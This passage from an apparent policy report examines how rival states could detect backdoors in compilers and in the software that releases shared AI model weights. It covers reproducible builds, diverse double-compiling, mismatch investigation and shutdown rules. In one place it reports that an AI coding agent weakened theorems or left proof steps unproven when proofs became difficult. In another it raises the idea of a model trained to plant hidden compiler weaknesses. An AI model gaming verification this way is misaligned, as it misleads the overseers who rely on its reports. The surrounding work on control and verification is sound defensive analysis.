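2. These translators build a simple assembler, then a minimal C compiler, and finally M2-Planet, which compiles a limited form of C.
3. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs programs in the Scheme language and comes with a C compiler written in Scheme.
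4. Mes compiles a modified tcc, which leads to GCC 2.95.3 and then to newer versions. More than 22,000 Guix packages ultimately depend on this chain.

StageX, another Linux project, starts from only 181 bytes, according to *bootstrapping journey*. It also begins with hex0, so it is less of an alternative than it seems.

Researchers have built a C toolchain starting from the POSIX shell, the standard command language of Unix-like systems. Several independent programs can run shell commands, so an attacker would have to corrupt whichever one the tester chose. In the email *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, Gilmore (2026) wrote of expecting to scoff at the researchers' paper but being "quite impressed".

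The seed sizes are slightly misleading because they leave out the software that runs the build. When Guix announced the 357-byte seed, it still used a 25 MiB binary to direct the early steps and needed a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The live-bootstrap project aims to build a complete operating system from minimal seeds. It can start with a tiny kernel written in hex0's notation and work up to Linux, but its developers say nobody can yet do this without first preparing files on another computer.

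Most of this work covers only x86 processors, the type in most PCs. The Guix project's announcement promised versions for two other processor families, Arm and RISC-V. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) for June, one developer described adapting an old GCC to RISC-V as "done" but "probably not great", and another had a working draft of Mes's compiler for 64-bit Arm. A participant also noted that the two kernels simple enough for the early stages ran only on 32-bit x86.

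People also still need to read the source code when the seed is small, because the pop-up attack Wheeler describes could begin in any of the old compilers in the chain. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* helps by listing the sources and steps so outsiders can trace them. For the nine states, this reading would probably cost far more than the computer time. They would have to do it only once for each version of the chain, and they could then use the final compiler as a second compiler in DDC.

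### Operating systems and processors

A corrupted operating system could give the compiler an altered source file, or change the binary as the compiler saves it. So some states could use Debian and others openEuler, a Linux distribution that began at Huawei. The openEuler project's *Reproducible Builds Safeguard Software Supply Chain* (2023) reports that 98% of more than 6,000 core packages were reproducible on Arm and x86 in 2022. The project's developers used their own comparison tools and a program that feeds each build the same time and random numbers.

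The two distributions have different maintainers and build servers, but both use the Linux kernel, so a flaw in the kernel would affect both. FreeBSD, a separate free operating system, can run many Linux programs, so a state could use it to run exactly the tools in the build record on a different kernel. The state would first have to test that the tools behave the same way on FreeBSD.

AI has made a new kernel much cheaper to write. Kurtzer's *Ginux* describes an independent kernel that a coding agent wrote in 11 days and that runs some unmodified Linux programs. The agent wrote about 139,000 lines of code for about $8,000 in fees, according to Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026). Kurtzer calls it a research prototype and notes that nobody has independently audited its security, so FreeBSD is the safer choice for now.

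A compromised processor could also alter a program during compilation, although it would have to recognise what it was compiling. The simplest precaution is to use both Intel and AMD machines. They run the same x86 instructions, so the agreed tools work on either without changes. But both companies are American, so a rival of the United States might want some tests run on processors designed elsewhere.

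Gevers announced in May 2026 that Debian, a widely used operating system, had recently added loong64, its version for LoongArch, to its archive. LoongArch is a processor family from the Chinese company Loongson, with its own instruction set. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run Debian on Chinese-designed processors, and other states could compile the same source code on their own hardware.

A LoongArch processor cannot run x86 programs directly. One workaround is to run the agreed build image unchanged in an emulator such as QEMU, a program that imitates an x86 machine. Emulation is slow, but the enforcement software is small. The laboratory should compile the emulator itself, since a corrupted one could alter the result.

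The other option is cross-compilation, which means compiling on one type of processor for another. Working on LoongArch, the laboratory uses its second compiler to turn the common compiler's source into a program that runs on LoongArch but produces x86 code. It then uses this program to compile the same source. The result should match the other states' x86 compiler bit for bit, provided the compiler produces the same output on any machine. The Go toolchain already meets this condition.

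Neither option protects against a compromised chip in the shared data centre.

### The people who maintain the tools

Tools that look separate may depend on the same people. If one company employs the main developers of two compilers, a single order from its government could compromise both. The states should find out who writes, approves and publishes each tool, and avoid relying on a set of tools that are all controlled by the same organisation or government.

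StageX tries to limit the power of individual maintainers. Grove and Vick (2026) summarise its aim in *StageX* as "No trust in a single human or computer". Before users rely on a binary, they can check that at least two maintainers built it independently and signed identical output, according to *Reproducible Builds & Supply Chain Integrity*. This stops one maintainer from secretly changing a binary, but not from adding malicious code to the source that everyone compiles.

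A state could avoid relying on outside maintainers by writing its own second compiler. Until recently, this would have taken a team of specialists a long time.

### Compilers written by AI

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a C compiler in two weeks in early 2026, for just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build a working Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

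The price soon fell much further. In August, *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash had written a C compiler in 123 hours for $44.38 in model fees. At that price, nine compilers would cost about $400, plus the time of the people who set up the work and test the results.

The researchers tried this compiler on 100 randomly generated programs. At first it compiled six wrongly and could not compile another 29. After repairs, 93 passed, and the other seven timed out both with this compiler and with Clang. Writing a C compiler has become a standard exercise for AI agents. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, compares each agent's compiler with GCC on about 900 programs.

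Compilers like these are good enough for DDC, which does not need a fast or complete second compiler. An ordinary mistake would probably cause a mismatch and waste the specialists' time rather than let a corrupted compiler pass the test.

But they are less independent than they look. Carlini's compiler had no reliable assembler or linker of its own, so he used GCC's for his demonstration. The agents also used GCC as a reference when looking for bugs, and may have copied some of its mistakes.

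A more serious problem is that the agents in both projects wrote their compilers in Rust, so building them required a Rust compiler. Hidden code in that Rust compiler could have passed into both. A state should ask for a compiler written in C, which it can build from a small seed. The compiler should also be much shorter, since it only has to compile the common toolchain and experts would struggle to review 100,000 lines.

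Different models may also have the same weaknesses because they learned from much of the same public code. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, tested Carlini's compiler and found that it handled correct programs well but was very poor at spotting incorrect ones. He attributed this to the model's training data, since most published C code does not contain such errors. A shared failure to spot invalid code matters little for DDC, where the source is known to be valid.

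Deliberate tampering is a bigger concern. Somebody could train a model to plant a subtle weakness whenever it writes a compiler. If all nine states used that model, all nine second compilers might contain the weakness. It would be visible in their source code, but reviewers could easily miss it. Jones found that one of the compiler's optimisations appeared to do nothing, although the source contained code that supposedly performed it.

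An attacker would also need to plant matching code in the common compiler's binary to defeat DDC. That is difficult, but attacking one model is easier than attacking nine compilers from unrelated teams.

The states can reduce this risk by using models from rival countries, such as Claude and DeepSeek, to write the compilers. They should check the history of the code as well as the name of the model, because one compiler can contain code from two models. For example, Huang and colleagues also had GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, write a separate compiler and then let DeepSeek continue the work. At least two states from rival blocs should use a compiler that people wrote before AI models could write one. AI-written compilers are cheap, but the states should add them to these older compilers rather than replace the older ones.

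### Proofs that do not depend on the author

A mathematical proof can let people trust a compiler without trusting whoever wrote it. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. A small program can check every step of the proof. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

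If the nine states adopted such a compiler, they would have much less reason to fear that an ordinary compiler bug had put the same error into all nine binaries. But Silva and Pereira point out that the guarantee is worthless if somebody has corrupted the compiler's own binary. CompCert's developers build it with a compiler for another language, OCaml, and that compiler could insert hidden code. The states would still need DDC or a small seed. Malka and colleagues mention one suitable project, Camlboot, which rebuilds the OCaml toolchain from source.

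AI is also making proofs easier to produce. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a verified compiler for a small new language in 34 days. The agent produced all the code and proofs. Rinard supervised the work but did not read the verified code, because the proofs made that unnecessary.

He did have to watch what the agent was proving, because it sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left a step unproven when a proof became difficult. Testing also found that the compiler was using a part of the processor that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. A proof could easily have missed this mistake because the mathematical description of the machine did not include that rule. The nine states would therefore have to read the theorem and the description of the machine themselves,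 even if they never looked at the proof.

Translation validation checks each compilation separately, so the whole compiler does not have to be proved correct. In Rinard's compiler, each optimisation produces a certificate along with the altered program. A verified checker discards the change unless the certificate shows that the new program behaves like the old one. The optimisation code can therefore contain mistakes, or even be malicious, without making the finished program wrong.

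Researchers have used translation validation to check the binary of seL4, a small operating system kernel whose C source had already been proved correct. They compiled the kernel with GCC and translated both the source and the binary into a common mathematical form. They then used automated provers to show, one function at a time, that the binary did only what the source allowed. The proof does not assume that GCC worked correctly.

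This method could suit the approval counter very well because the program is small and simple. By checking the finished binary, a state could detect a backdoor introduced by the compiler, the linker or any later utility, even if it had failed to reproduce the binary exactly.

The state would still have to trust its checker and the mathematical description of the processor. Silva and Pereira also warn that validation may fail because of a limitation in the checker rather than an error in the program. The states may have to write the approval counter in a simple style and turn off some optimisations so that the checker can validate it.

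### A minimum and a stronger standard

No published standard specifies how different rival states' build tools should be. The table and the two standards below are inferences from the evidence above, and any cost given without a price is a rough judgement.

| Layer | What a shared fault could do | How to vary it and keep the same output | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Add the same backdoor in every state | Run DDC with an unrelated second compiler | Nothing for existing compilers, or $44 to $20,000 in fees for a new one, plus specialists' time |
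| Linker and utilities | Alter the program after compilation | Use a separate set in DDC and rebuild the agreed ones | Some weeks of specialists' time |
| Bootstrap seed | Reach every tool built from it | Build from hex0 or from a shell | Little computing, but perhaps months of reading |
| Operating system | Change files as tools read or save them | Run the agreed tools on another kernel | Free software, plus testing |
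| Processor | Alter programs while they compile | Change the manufacturer, emulate or cross-compile | A few ordinary computers and slower builds |
| Maintainers | Put malicious code into several tools | Choose tools from separate organisations and blocs | Staff time and a smaller choice of tools |

At each layer, at least two states from rival blocs should avoid the product that most of the others use. If seven states build on Intel processors, for example, the other two should use something else. One clean test is enough to expose a corrupted compiler, but only if the state that runs it reports the result. A state that had planted the corruption would keep quiet, and its allies might too, so the second state has to come from a rival bloc.

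This minimum protects against a fault in one layer, but an attacker might corrupt two. Suppose a popular linker and a popular operating system each contain hidden code that can insert the same backdoor on its own. A state that avoids the linker but uses the operating system will get the corrupted result, and so will a state that does the opposite, even though the nine states together have some variety at each layer.

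Under the stronger standard, at least one state in each rival bloc would therefore use a separate set of tools and machines, from the seed to the processor. That set would share only the agreed source code with the most common set and with the rival bloc's separate set. Each of these states would also use translation validation to check the finished approval counter.

The nine states could apply the minimum standard to every release and the stronger one whenever they adopt a new compiler. The extra variety will cause more mismatches between untampered builds, as Wheeler found when he tested tcc, so the states will need a way to tell these mismatches from ones caused by tampering.

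## Telling a harmless mismatch from tampering

When a rebuild does not match, states cannot tell why by comparing the two hashes. With a good hash function, changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash, so a different build date alters the hash about as much as a backdoor does.

The states therefore have to compare the files. The chips report only the hash of the deployed binary, *B*, so the data centre's operators must supply a copy of *B*. Each state should first hash this copy. If the result does not match the attested hash, the operators have sent the wrong file, perhaps to hide the real one. Sharing the file should be safe because the states keep private keys out of it.

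No source describes how rival states would investigate a mismatch. The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. Their order is an inference from how developers and researchers investigate mismatches.

### From the build record to the first difference

The state should first check that it compiled the right source with the right tools, by hashing every input and comparing the hashes with the build record. Names and version numbers are not enough to identify an input. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Felix Moessbauer of Siemens had found Debian source packages listed several times under the same name and version but with different hashes. In such cases, even Debian's build records do not show exactly which package went into a build.

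The build record may also point to the revision before a release script's last edit. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes an automated tool that followed such a record for the Python package freezegun. The tool was supposed to rebuild version 1.5.2 but produced 1.5.1 without reporting an error.

Sometimes no published revision matches the source used for the official build. According to IzzyOnDroid's guide to failed rebuilds, if an Android app's manifest is the only file that differs, the developer probably did not build the official app from a clean copy of the published source.

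Next, the state should restore its build machine to the agreed starting image and repeat the build. If its own two builds differ, the build is not reproducible, and the mismatch is no reason to accuse anyone. Two builds may not reveal the problem. If the order in which parallel steps finish changes the output in one of every 20 builds on average, ten builds have a 40% chance of producing a different output at least once, while 50 have a 92% chance. Some builds should also run on different days, because a program that records the date but not the time can produce identical output in every build on the same day.

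If the state always gets the same wrong hash, it should swap environments with a state whose rebuild matched. Each sends the other a complete image of its build machine and compiles the software with the image it receives. If the wrong hash appears wherever the first state's image runs, the cause is in that image's tools, files or settings. If it appears on the first state's hardware with either image, the cause is more likely to be the processor, the firmware or the operators.

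The two states can then find the cause by replacing half of the components that differ between the images, rebuilding to see which half contains it, and repeating the process on that half. With 200 differing components, this takes only about eight builds if a single component causes the mismatch. A state should run a rival's image on an isolated machine and not count the result towards the threshold, since the image might contain a corrupted tool.

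The swap does not help if all nine states get the same result and only *B* differs. They then need the image used to build *B*. If the state that supplied *B* cannot reproduce it from its own image, either its records are incomplete or it is withholding something.

When two environments give different results, the states should compare the intermediate files. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems*, by Shi, Wen and colleagues, describes a tool developed at Huawei that records each program run during a build, the files it reads and writes, and their hashes. An investigator can use these records to find the earliest program that received identical inputs but produced different outputs. If the source file for the approval counter is the same in both builds but the object file is not, the difference arose during compilation. Later files will usually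 differ too because they contain the object file that differs.

The last step is to examine the first differing file. Diffoscope, a free tool from the Reproducible Builds project, unpacks archives, including nested ones, and converts many kinds of file into readable text before comparing them. For a compiled program, it can list the processor instructions of both versions side by side. The states might find that the only difference is a date, or that the number six in the approval counter has become a one.

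Most harmless differences fall into a few familiar kinds. Solarin's *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) analysed 954 diffoscope reports on software images. All of them showed differences in file metadata such as timestamps, 78% in file order, 43% in system logs and 37% in caches. But an attacker could disguise tampering as one of these, and a harmless change, such as a slightly different compiler version, can look alarming because it may rearrange thousands of instructions.

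The states should therefore test any explanation by correcting the suspected cause and rebuilding. Solarin and colleagues did this in their study of open-source packages. Two researchers first examined 48 mismatches by hand, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. They then gave another 134 to an AI coding agent, which had to correct each suspected cause and show that the rebuilt package came closer to the original. A second agent reviewed the conclusions.

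If one of the nine states blames the build date for a mismatch, it should set the clock to the date found in *B* and compile the software again. If the new hash equals that of *B*, the date was the only difference. If the hashes still differ, something remains unexplained and the investigation has to continue, even if the new build is closer to *B* than the last one.

### What the pattern of results suggests

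The states can use the pattern of matches and mismatches to decide where to look first. The table applies if all nine states compiled the same source and reported their hashes.

| Result | Harmless explanation | How tampering could cause it | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states match *B* and one does not | A mistake or a faulty machine in one state | The eight share a corrupted tool, or the one is lying | Have states from rival blocs build with the ninth state's image |
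| All nine agree with one another but not with *B* | The build record omits a step, or the operators installed another version | Somebody altered *B* during or after compilation | Ask whoever built *B* for the image and intermediate files |
| Four allies match *B* and the other five share a different hash | The allies have the same machines or the same copy of a tool | The allies are vouching for a binary that one of them altered | Swap images between the two groups |
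| All nine get different hashes | The build is not reproducible | An alteration could be hidden among the other differences | Repeat the build on one machine |

If eight states' rebuilds match and the ninth's does not, the ninth state has usually made a mistake. The others still should not dismiss the mismatch by majority vote, as with diverse double-compiling. They can check that the ninth state reported its hash honestly by repeating the build with the ninth state's build image.

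A split along alliance lines can look like a conspiracy even when it is harmless, because allies often buy the same computers and download tools from the same place. If a fault hit five of the nine states at random, the chance that it would hit exactly the five outside the alliance would be 1 in 126, but shared computers and tools make such a split more likely. Swapping build images helps the states tell the two explanations apart. If the five outsiders build with the allies' image and get *B*, the allies did not invent their reports, and the states can look for the tool that causes the difference, though that tool could still be corrupted.

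The cause of a mismatch is easier to find if each state publishes details of its machine and tools with its hash. Malka and Engelen suggest collecting this information alongside signed build results, so that researchers can study how each component affects the output. If all five outsiders used a processor that none of the allies used, the states would know what to test first.

### How likely tampering is after a mismatch

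Before an investigation, how strongly a mismatch suggests tampering depends on how often untampered software fails to match. Suppose somebody tampers with one release in 10,000, and tampering always causes a mismatch. (It might not if every rebuilder had the same corrupted compiler.) Suppose also that 2% of rebuilds of untampered releases fail to match for harmless reasons.

Out of a million releases, 100 would then contain tampering, and all 100 would cause a mismatch. Of the other 999,900, about 20,000 would also cause one. Tampering would therefore account for only 100 of roughly 20,100 mismatches, or about 0.5%.

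If the harmless mismatch rate were 1 in 100,000, about ten untampered releases in a million would fail to match. Tampering would then account for 100 of 110 mismatches, or about 91%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let *t* be the probability of tampering before the rebuild and *m* the harmless mismatch rate. After a mismatch, the probability of tampering is:

*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*) × *m*)

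Rival governments will disagree about *t*. A suspicious one might think that somebody has tampered with one release in 100.

| Harmless mismatch rate | Probability of tampering if *t* is 1 in 10,000 | Probability of tampering if *t* is 1 in 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

If 2% of rebuilds mismatch for harmless reasons, one government will regard a mismatch as a nuisance while the other sees a one-in-three chance of tampering. If only 1 in 100,000 do, both will think tampering is the likely cause. A highly reproducible build therefore makes it easier for governments that distrust each other to agree on what a mismatch means.

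The 2% rate is realistic for good open-source software. About 2.8% of packages in Debian's coming release fail to match on amd64, and 6% of the old F-Droid apps that Nanni and colleagues managed to rebuild did not match.

It would be hard to show that the rate of harmless mismatches is as low as 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident, the states would need about 300,000 rebuilds in a row without a mismatch. If each build took a minute, nine machines could do this in a little over three weeks. But automatic builds would not show how often a technician uses the wrong file, and such mistakes would probably be more common than 1 in 100,000.

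A good investigation can make up for a higher rate of harmless mismatches. Suppose *m* is 2% and investigators can explain 99% of harmless mismatches but never mistake tampering for a harmless mismatch. Unexplained harmless mismatches would then occur in only 0.02% of rebuilds. If *t* is 1 in 10,000, the probability of tampering would be 0.5% when the mismatch appeared and 33% if the investigators failed to explain it.

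Mismatches in several states are stronger evidence of tampering than a mismatch in one, but the difference is smaller than it seems. If harmless mismatches in different states were independent, mismatches in two states would raise the probability of tampering from 0.5% to 20%. But one error in the shared build record could cause a mismatch in all nine states.

Even a 0.5% chance of tampering may be too high for a program that guards the weights, so the states cannot use the probability alone to decide what to keep running.

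### Huawei's explainable builds

Some differences may be harmless but difficult to remove. The nine states would have to decide whether a rebuild can count as a match when they all understand how it differs.

Shi and colleagues, most of whom worked for Huawei, argue that it can. What they call a verifiable build, unlike a reproducible one, may contain differences that somebody has explained. Their process deals with differences in three ways:

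- **Remediation** changes the source code or build instructions to remove the cause.
- **Controlling** intercepts a build tool's request for something variable, such as the time, and returns a fixed value.
- **Interpretation** leaves the difference in place and documents its location, its cause and the reason for keeping it.

Huawei uses interpretation, which means explaining a mismatch, mainly for differences caused by digital signatures and by commercial tools whose code it could not change. One Microsoft program, for example, inserted random numbers into help files. An explanation is acceptable only if an independent auditor can reproduce the difference and agrees with the reasoning. Huawei gives the auditor the source code, the build environment and a list of every intercepted request. The auditor can remove items from this list to see what effect they have.

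The researchers applied their process to three Huawei systems. The largest had about 73,000 output files. Before the process, 88% of them were identical in two builds, and afterwards 99.99% were. Only one file needed an explanation. The next largest system went from 83% to 99.7%, with six files explained, and the smallest reached 100%. Britain's evaluation centre checked the released versions of these systems, and the researchers cite its verification of eight product builds as support for their method.

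The researchers also tried the process on CentOS, a free version of Linux, by building 2,218 of its packages twice. Of 94,888 output files, 5,021 needed an explanation and 52 remained unexplained. Rival governments would struggle to agree on that many explained files, though agreeing on one is manageable. The researchers add that explaining the differences may have to start again with each new build, because their location and content can change.

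Controlling is more useful to the nine states because it produces identical files, but it adds a security risk. On Linux, Huawei's tool loads its own code into the compiler and other programs as they run, so a corrupted copy could alter the binary. The states would have to review the tool as carefully as the compiler. For a program as small as the approval counter, correcting the source and build instructions would be simpler.

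### Comparing files after removing expected differences

Explaining differences one at a time is too slow for large software collections. Normalisation automates the work by removing expected differences from both files before comparing them. Let *n* be the program that does this. Instead of requiring *B* = *C*ᵢ(*S*), a state would require:

*n*(*B*) = *n*(*C*ᵢ(*S*))

Dietrich and White tested this idea on popular Python packages. Two automated tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild, tried to rebuild 10,449 releases. Macaron completed 7,106 rebuilds and OSS Rebuild completed 5,908, but only 15.4% and 19.1% of these, respectively, were identical to the published packages. An engineer who treated every mismatch as a possible attack would have had thousands to investigate. The researchers warn that people who receive so many false alarms start ignoring alarms, including the few that matter.

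Their own tool, daleq4py, turns each package into a table of facts about its files. It then applies written rules that delete or rewrite some of these facts, and compares the two tables. One rule removes the name and version of the program that built the package if that program is on a list of trusted ones. Other rules ignore comments in Python code or differences in how files mark the end of a line. The tool records the rules it used, so a reviewer can see why it accepted two packages as equivalent.

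Before comparing the packages, the researchers checked whether each rebuild had used the same source code as the original. Of the rebuilds that passed, daleq4py established equivalence for 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's. These percentages exclude rebuilds that failed the source check, so they are not directly comparable with 15.4% and 19.1%. Across all completed rebuilds, daleq4py established equivalence for about 50% of Macaron's and 74% of OSS Rebuild's, which is still a large improvement.

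The study excluded packages that contain compiled code, so the results may not apply to the enforcement software. Ignoring a changed comment in a Python file is much easier to justify than ignoring a changed instruction in a binary.

Normalisation also lets an attacker hide changes, because anything that *n* removes can change without causing a mismatch, and the program might use it when it runs. Stegerman (2023), in *hiding data/code in Android APK embedded signatures*, demonstrated this with two copies of an app that had the same valid signature but behaved differently because of extra data stored alongside the signature.

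An attacker might also try to deceive the comparison tool. Daleq4py stores each file's hash under a special label, and a malicious package could include a forged entry with the same kind of label. The tool renames such entries and gives a warning. Dietrich and White designed their rules to remove only information that does not affect a package's behaviour, but they relied on careful review rather than a machine-checked proof.

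Normalisation reduces harmless mismatches, but it also means that tampering may not always cause a mismatch. If the normalisation rules would miss one in ten possible alterations, the states could still detect far fewer than 90% of attacks, because an attacker who had read the rules would choose an alteration that they miss.

That risk may be worth taking for a collection of thousands of packages, where the alternative is to ignore most mismatches. The nine states have only one program to check, so they can do the work needed to make it exactly reproducible. They should use explanations and normalisation to find the cause of a mismatch, then correct the software or the build record and rebuild until the hashes are equal. A state that has a convincing explanation but no identical rebuild should still report a mismatch.

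If the states ever had to allow an exception, they should specify the exact bytes that may differ, the values those bytes may take and the release the exception applies to. Each state should write its own comparison program, which could be very short if it had to ignore only a few bytes.

### How Google's Play Store broke Signal's rebuilds

A harmless mismatch can lead to a more complicated test, as it did for the messaging app Signal. Since 2016, Signal has published instructions for rebuilding its Android app and comparing the result with the copy on a user's phone. The comparison script skipped a few files that were bound to differ, such as those containing signatures.

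In October 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that changes to Google's Play Store had broken this process. Greyson Parrelli, a Signal developer, explained that the store was adding language and resource information to some of the app's files. The script could not skip those files, because they also contained material that users needed to check. Parrelli hesitated to make the "currently-very-readable" script more complicated but saw no other reasonable option.

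Signal's *Update reproducible build script to handle acceptable resource differences* solved the problem with a new script that ignores what the instructions call "extra harmless metadata added by the Play Store". The change added 1,736 lines across eight files and removed 70. The developers also deleted a sentence in the instructions that described the script as short and easy to examine. Users can again see a message that the apps match, but they now have to trust a more complicated definition of a match.

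Google's change had an innocent purpose, so a user who took the mismatch as proof of spyware would have been wrong. But Google had still altered the app after Signal built it, and someone in its position could have made a malicious change. Rebuilding the app alerted users to the change, but the developers had to examine the files to find out what it did.

The Play Store also sends different files to different types of phone. In the mailing-list discussion *can device-specific binaries ever be considered meaningfully reproducible?*, one participant objected that two friends with different phones could no longer compare results. Another replied that this was acceptable if the developers documented each version, much as Debian publishes separate files for different processors.

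The nine states can avoid both problems by installing the same binary on every machine and forbidding the installation software to change it. If a mismatch appears anyway, they should compare the file the rebuilders approved with the one the operators took from the machine. A difference between the two would mean the change happened during delivery or installation, so the states could stop looking for a fault in the compiler.

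## What keeps running while a mismatch is unresolved

Explaining a mismatch can take days or weeks, and meanwhile the states have to decide what the data centre may do. They can hold back a new release, return to the last version that every state's rebuild matched, suspend new authorisations or stop everything. No source sets out an interim rule for a disputed rebuild, so any rule for the nine states has to be inferred, mainly from proposals for AI chips and from arms control treaties.

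### What stopping does to the weights

A system fails closed if nobody can use what it guards when it stops working, like a vault that stays locked during a power cut. It fails open if it no longer restrains anyone, like an electric fence that has lost power.

The approval counter should fail closed. The weights stay encrypted on the data centre's disks, and the key is released only after a working program has counted six approvals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests encrypting weights before they leave a chip, possibly so that only certain other chips can decrypt them. Someone who stole the disks during a shutdown would then be unable to use the weights.

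But the system may fail open if some chips are already running the model, because they hold decrypted weights in memory and keep running after the approval counter stops. Software that limits computing power can also fail open if the chips accept any job when nothing is checking them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the opposite design, in which a chip needs regular authorisation and can disable itself if none arrives.

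Failing closed protects the weights but hurts everyone who relies on the model, and some states may suffer less than others. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might secretly bypass the controls on its own chips, then refuse to sign updates so that everyone else's chips lock. A state that had already stolen a copy of the weights would also gain from a shutdown, because it could keep using its copy while others lost access.

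They also describe a middle option. When its authorisation expires, a chip could fall back on a restrictive "baseline ruleset" that still allows small computations and perhaps some uses the authorities have already approved. In the nine-state data centre, the model could continue approved work, but nobody could obtain the weights or start anything new.

The states cannot rely on the suspect program to enforce such a suspension. If it contains a backdoor that counts a secret number as six approvals, it will release the weights even if all nine governments agree to send none. The states have to enforce the suspension from outside the program, for example by having guards from several states disconnect the cable that carries requests in and weights out.

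### Before a release goes live

A mismatch in a new release is the easier case, because the states can hold back the release and keep running the last version they all matched. The Debian rule that Gevers announced has the same effect. When it blocks a new version, the older version stays in the coming Debian release.

Holding a release can stop the chips entirely if the old version expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update should last for a limited time, such as three months, after which the chips lock, so that nobody can keep using outdated rules. To prevent one state from using the deadline as leverage over the others, they would let a majority of the approving states extend the current version. Five of the nine governments could do this while a dispute continued.

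One risk of extensions is that some states might agree to a stricter update, then secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in their own data centres. This would be harder in a single shared data centre, where all nine states can check the attested hash.

Waiting is more dangerous when the new release repairs a serious flaw. Suppose the flaw in the old version creates a 0.1% chance each day that the states will lose the weights, and there is a 0.5% chance that somebody has tampered with the repair. Waiting five days is then about as risky as installing the repair immediately. An attacker who had tampered with the repair might publicise the flaw to pressure the states into installing it. The states can avoid both risks by disconnecting the cable until they have a repair that matches, but nobody could obtain a new authorisation in the meantime.

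### When the software is already running

If the attested hash is no longer the one the states approved, somebody has loaded a different file, and compiler differences cannot be the reason. The operators may have installed an old version by mistake, which the states can check in minutes by comparing the hash with those of earlier releases. If the hash matches none of them, the states should stop everything at once.

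A mismatch can also appear when the attested hash has not changed, for example, if a state rebuilds the software months later with new tools and gets a different result. The state should then rebuild the previous version with those same new tools. If that version matches, the states can return to it. If it does not, the fault may be in the shared compiler or in the state's new tools, and the previous version may be no safer than the current one.

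Going back to an earlier version can be technically difficult because many chips will not load older software. Aarne and Petrie generally assume this protection, since without it a state could attest to having installed new rules and then secretly return to the old ones. The nine governments could make a controlled exception by signing the old hash again with a new serial number. Their signatures are in separate files, so nobody would have to rebuild the binary. For this to work, the chip would have to read the serial number from the signed approval, not the binary.

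The states should not return to a version with a known serious flaw, because an attacker could invent a mismatch to bring that flaw back. The operators should save the running binary and its logs before they change anything, because investigators will need them.

Unlike the British operators who kept Huawei's equipment running, the nine states cannot count on repairing the damage later, so whether they stop depends on what they can still lose.

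### When the risk justifies stopping

Let *p* be the probability that the running binary contains tampering, *L* the loss from running a tampered binary, and *H* the harm from stopping a sound one. If the states keep running the binary, their expected loss is *pL*. If they stop, it is (1 − *p*)*H*. They should therefore stop when:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*

which is the same as:

*p* > *H* / (*L* + *H*)

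If *L* is 100 times *H*, the states should stop the software when the probability of tampering exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The calculation of what a mismatch implies put that probability at 0.5% if 2% of sound releases fail to match, and at 91% if only 1 in 100,000 do. The states should therefore keep running the software in the first case and stop it in the second.

Even at 0.5%, the states should stop if losing the weights would be more than about 200 times as bad as a mistaken shutdown. A government that regards the model as a potential weapon might well judge the loss to be that much worse, especially if the shutdown would last only a day. *H* grows with the length of the shutdown, so the states should estimate it for a fixed period.

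They can also choose a cheaper measure than a complete stop. Suppose that suspending new authorisations would prevent 90% of *L* and cost a tenth of *H*. These numbers are only illustrative. With *L* still at 100 times *H*, the expected losses would be:

| Probability of tampering | Keep running | Suspend new authorisations | Stop everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.50*H* | 0.15*H* | 1.00*H* |
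| 33% | 33*H* | 3.4*H* | 0.67*H* |
| 91% | 91*H* | 9.1*H* | 0.09*H* |

A suspension has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 0.1% and 8%, and a complete stop is better above that. So the states might suspend authorisations when a mismatch first appears and the probability is 0.5%. If investigators fail to explain the mismatch, the probability could rise to 33%, as in the earlier example, and the states should then stop everything.

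Governments will not agree on these numbers during a crisis, so it would be more practical to agree beforehand on the events that trigger a suspension or a stop.

### States that lie or stay silent

Once a report of a mismatch has automatic consequences, some states may be dishonest about their results. A state might invent a mismatch to delay a release of the weights that would help a rival. A state that has planted a backdoor might falsely report a match to protect it. Another might discover a rival's backdoor and stay silent, hoping to use it.

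Invented mismatches also make real ones less credible. If states invented a mismatch for one release in 1,000, the chance that a reported mismatch meant tampering would fall from the 91% used above to about 9%.

Three possible rules handle these tactics differently:

| Who can suspend the software | Invented mismatch | False match | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one state, for as long as it likes | One liar can cause endless delay | One honest state can still raise the alarm | Does no harm if another state reports |
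| Any three states together | Two liars cannot cause delay | Two honest states cannot raise the alarm | Makes it harder to find three states |
| Any one state, for a limited time | One liar can cause only a short delay | One honest state can raise the alarm, but the culprit may wait for the hold to end | Does no harm if another state reports |

Aarne and Petrie see an argument for the unlimited veto because AI development affects everyone and should perhaps need the consent of all the major powers. But a veto over software that states already depend on could discourage them from joining. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Heim's observation that a remote off-switch could deter even allies from using controlled chips, and argues that several governments should have to authorise any use of the switch.

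The threshold of three works least well against a hidden backdoor. Perhaps only one state has tools clean enough to expose a corrupted compiler, and it would have to persuade two others whose own tests had found nothing.

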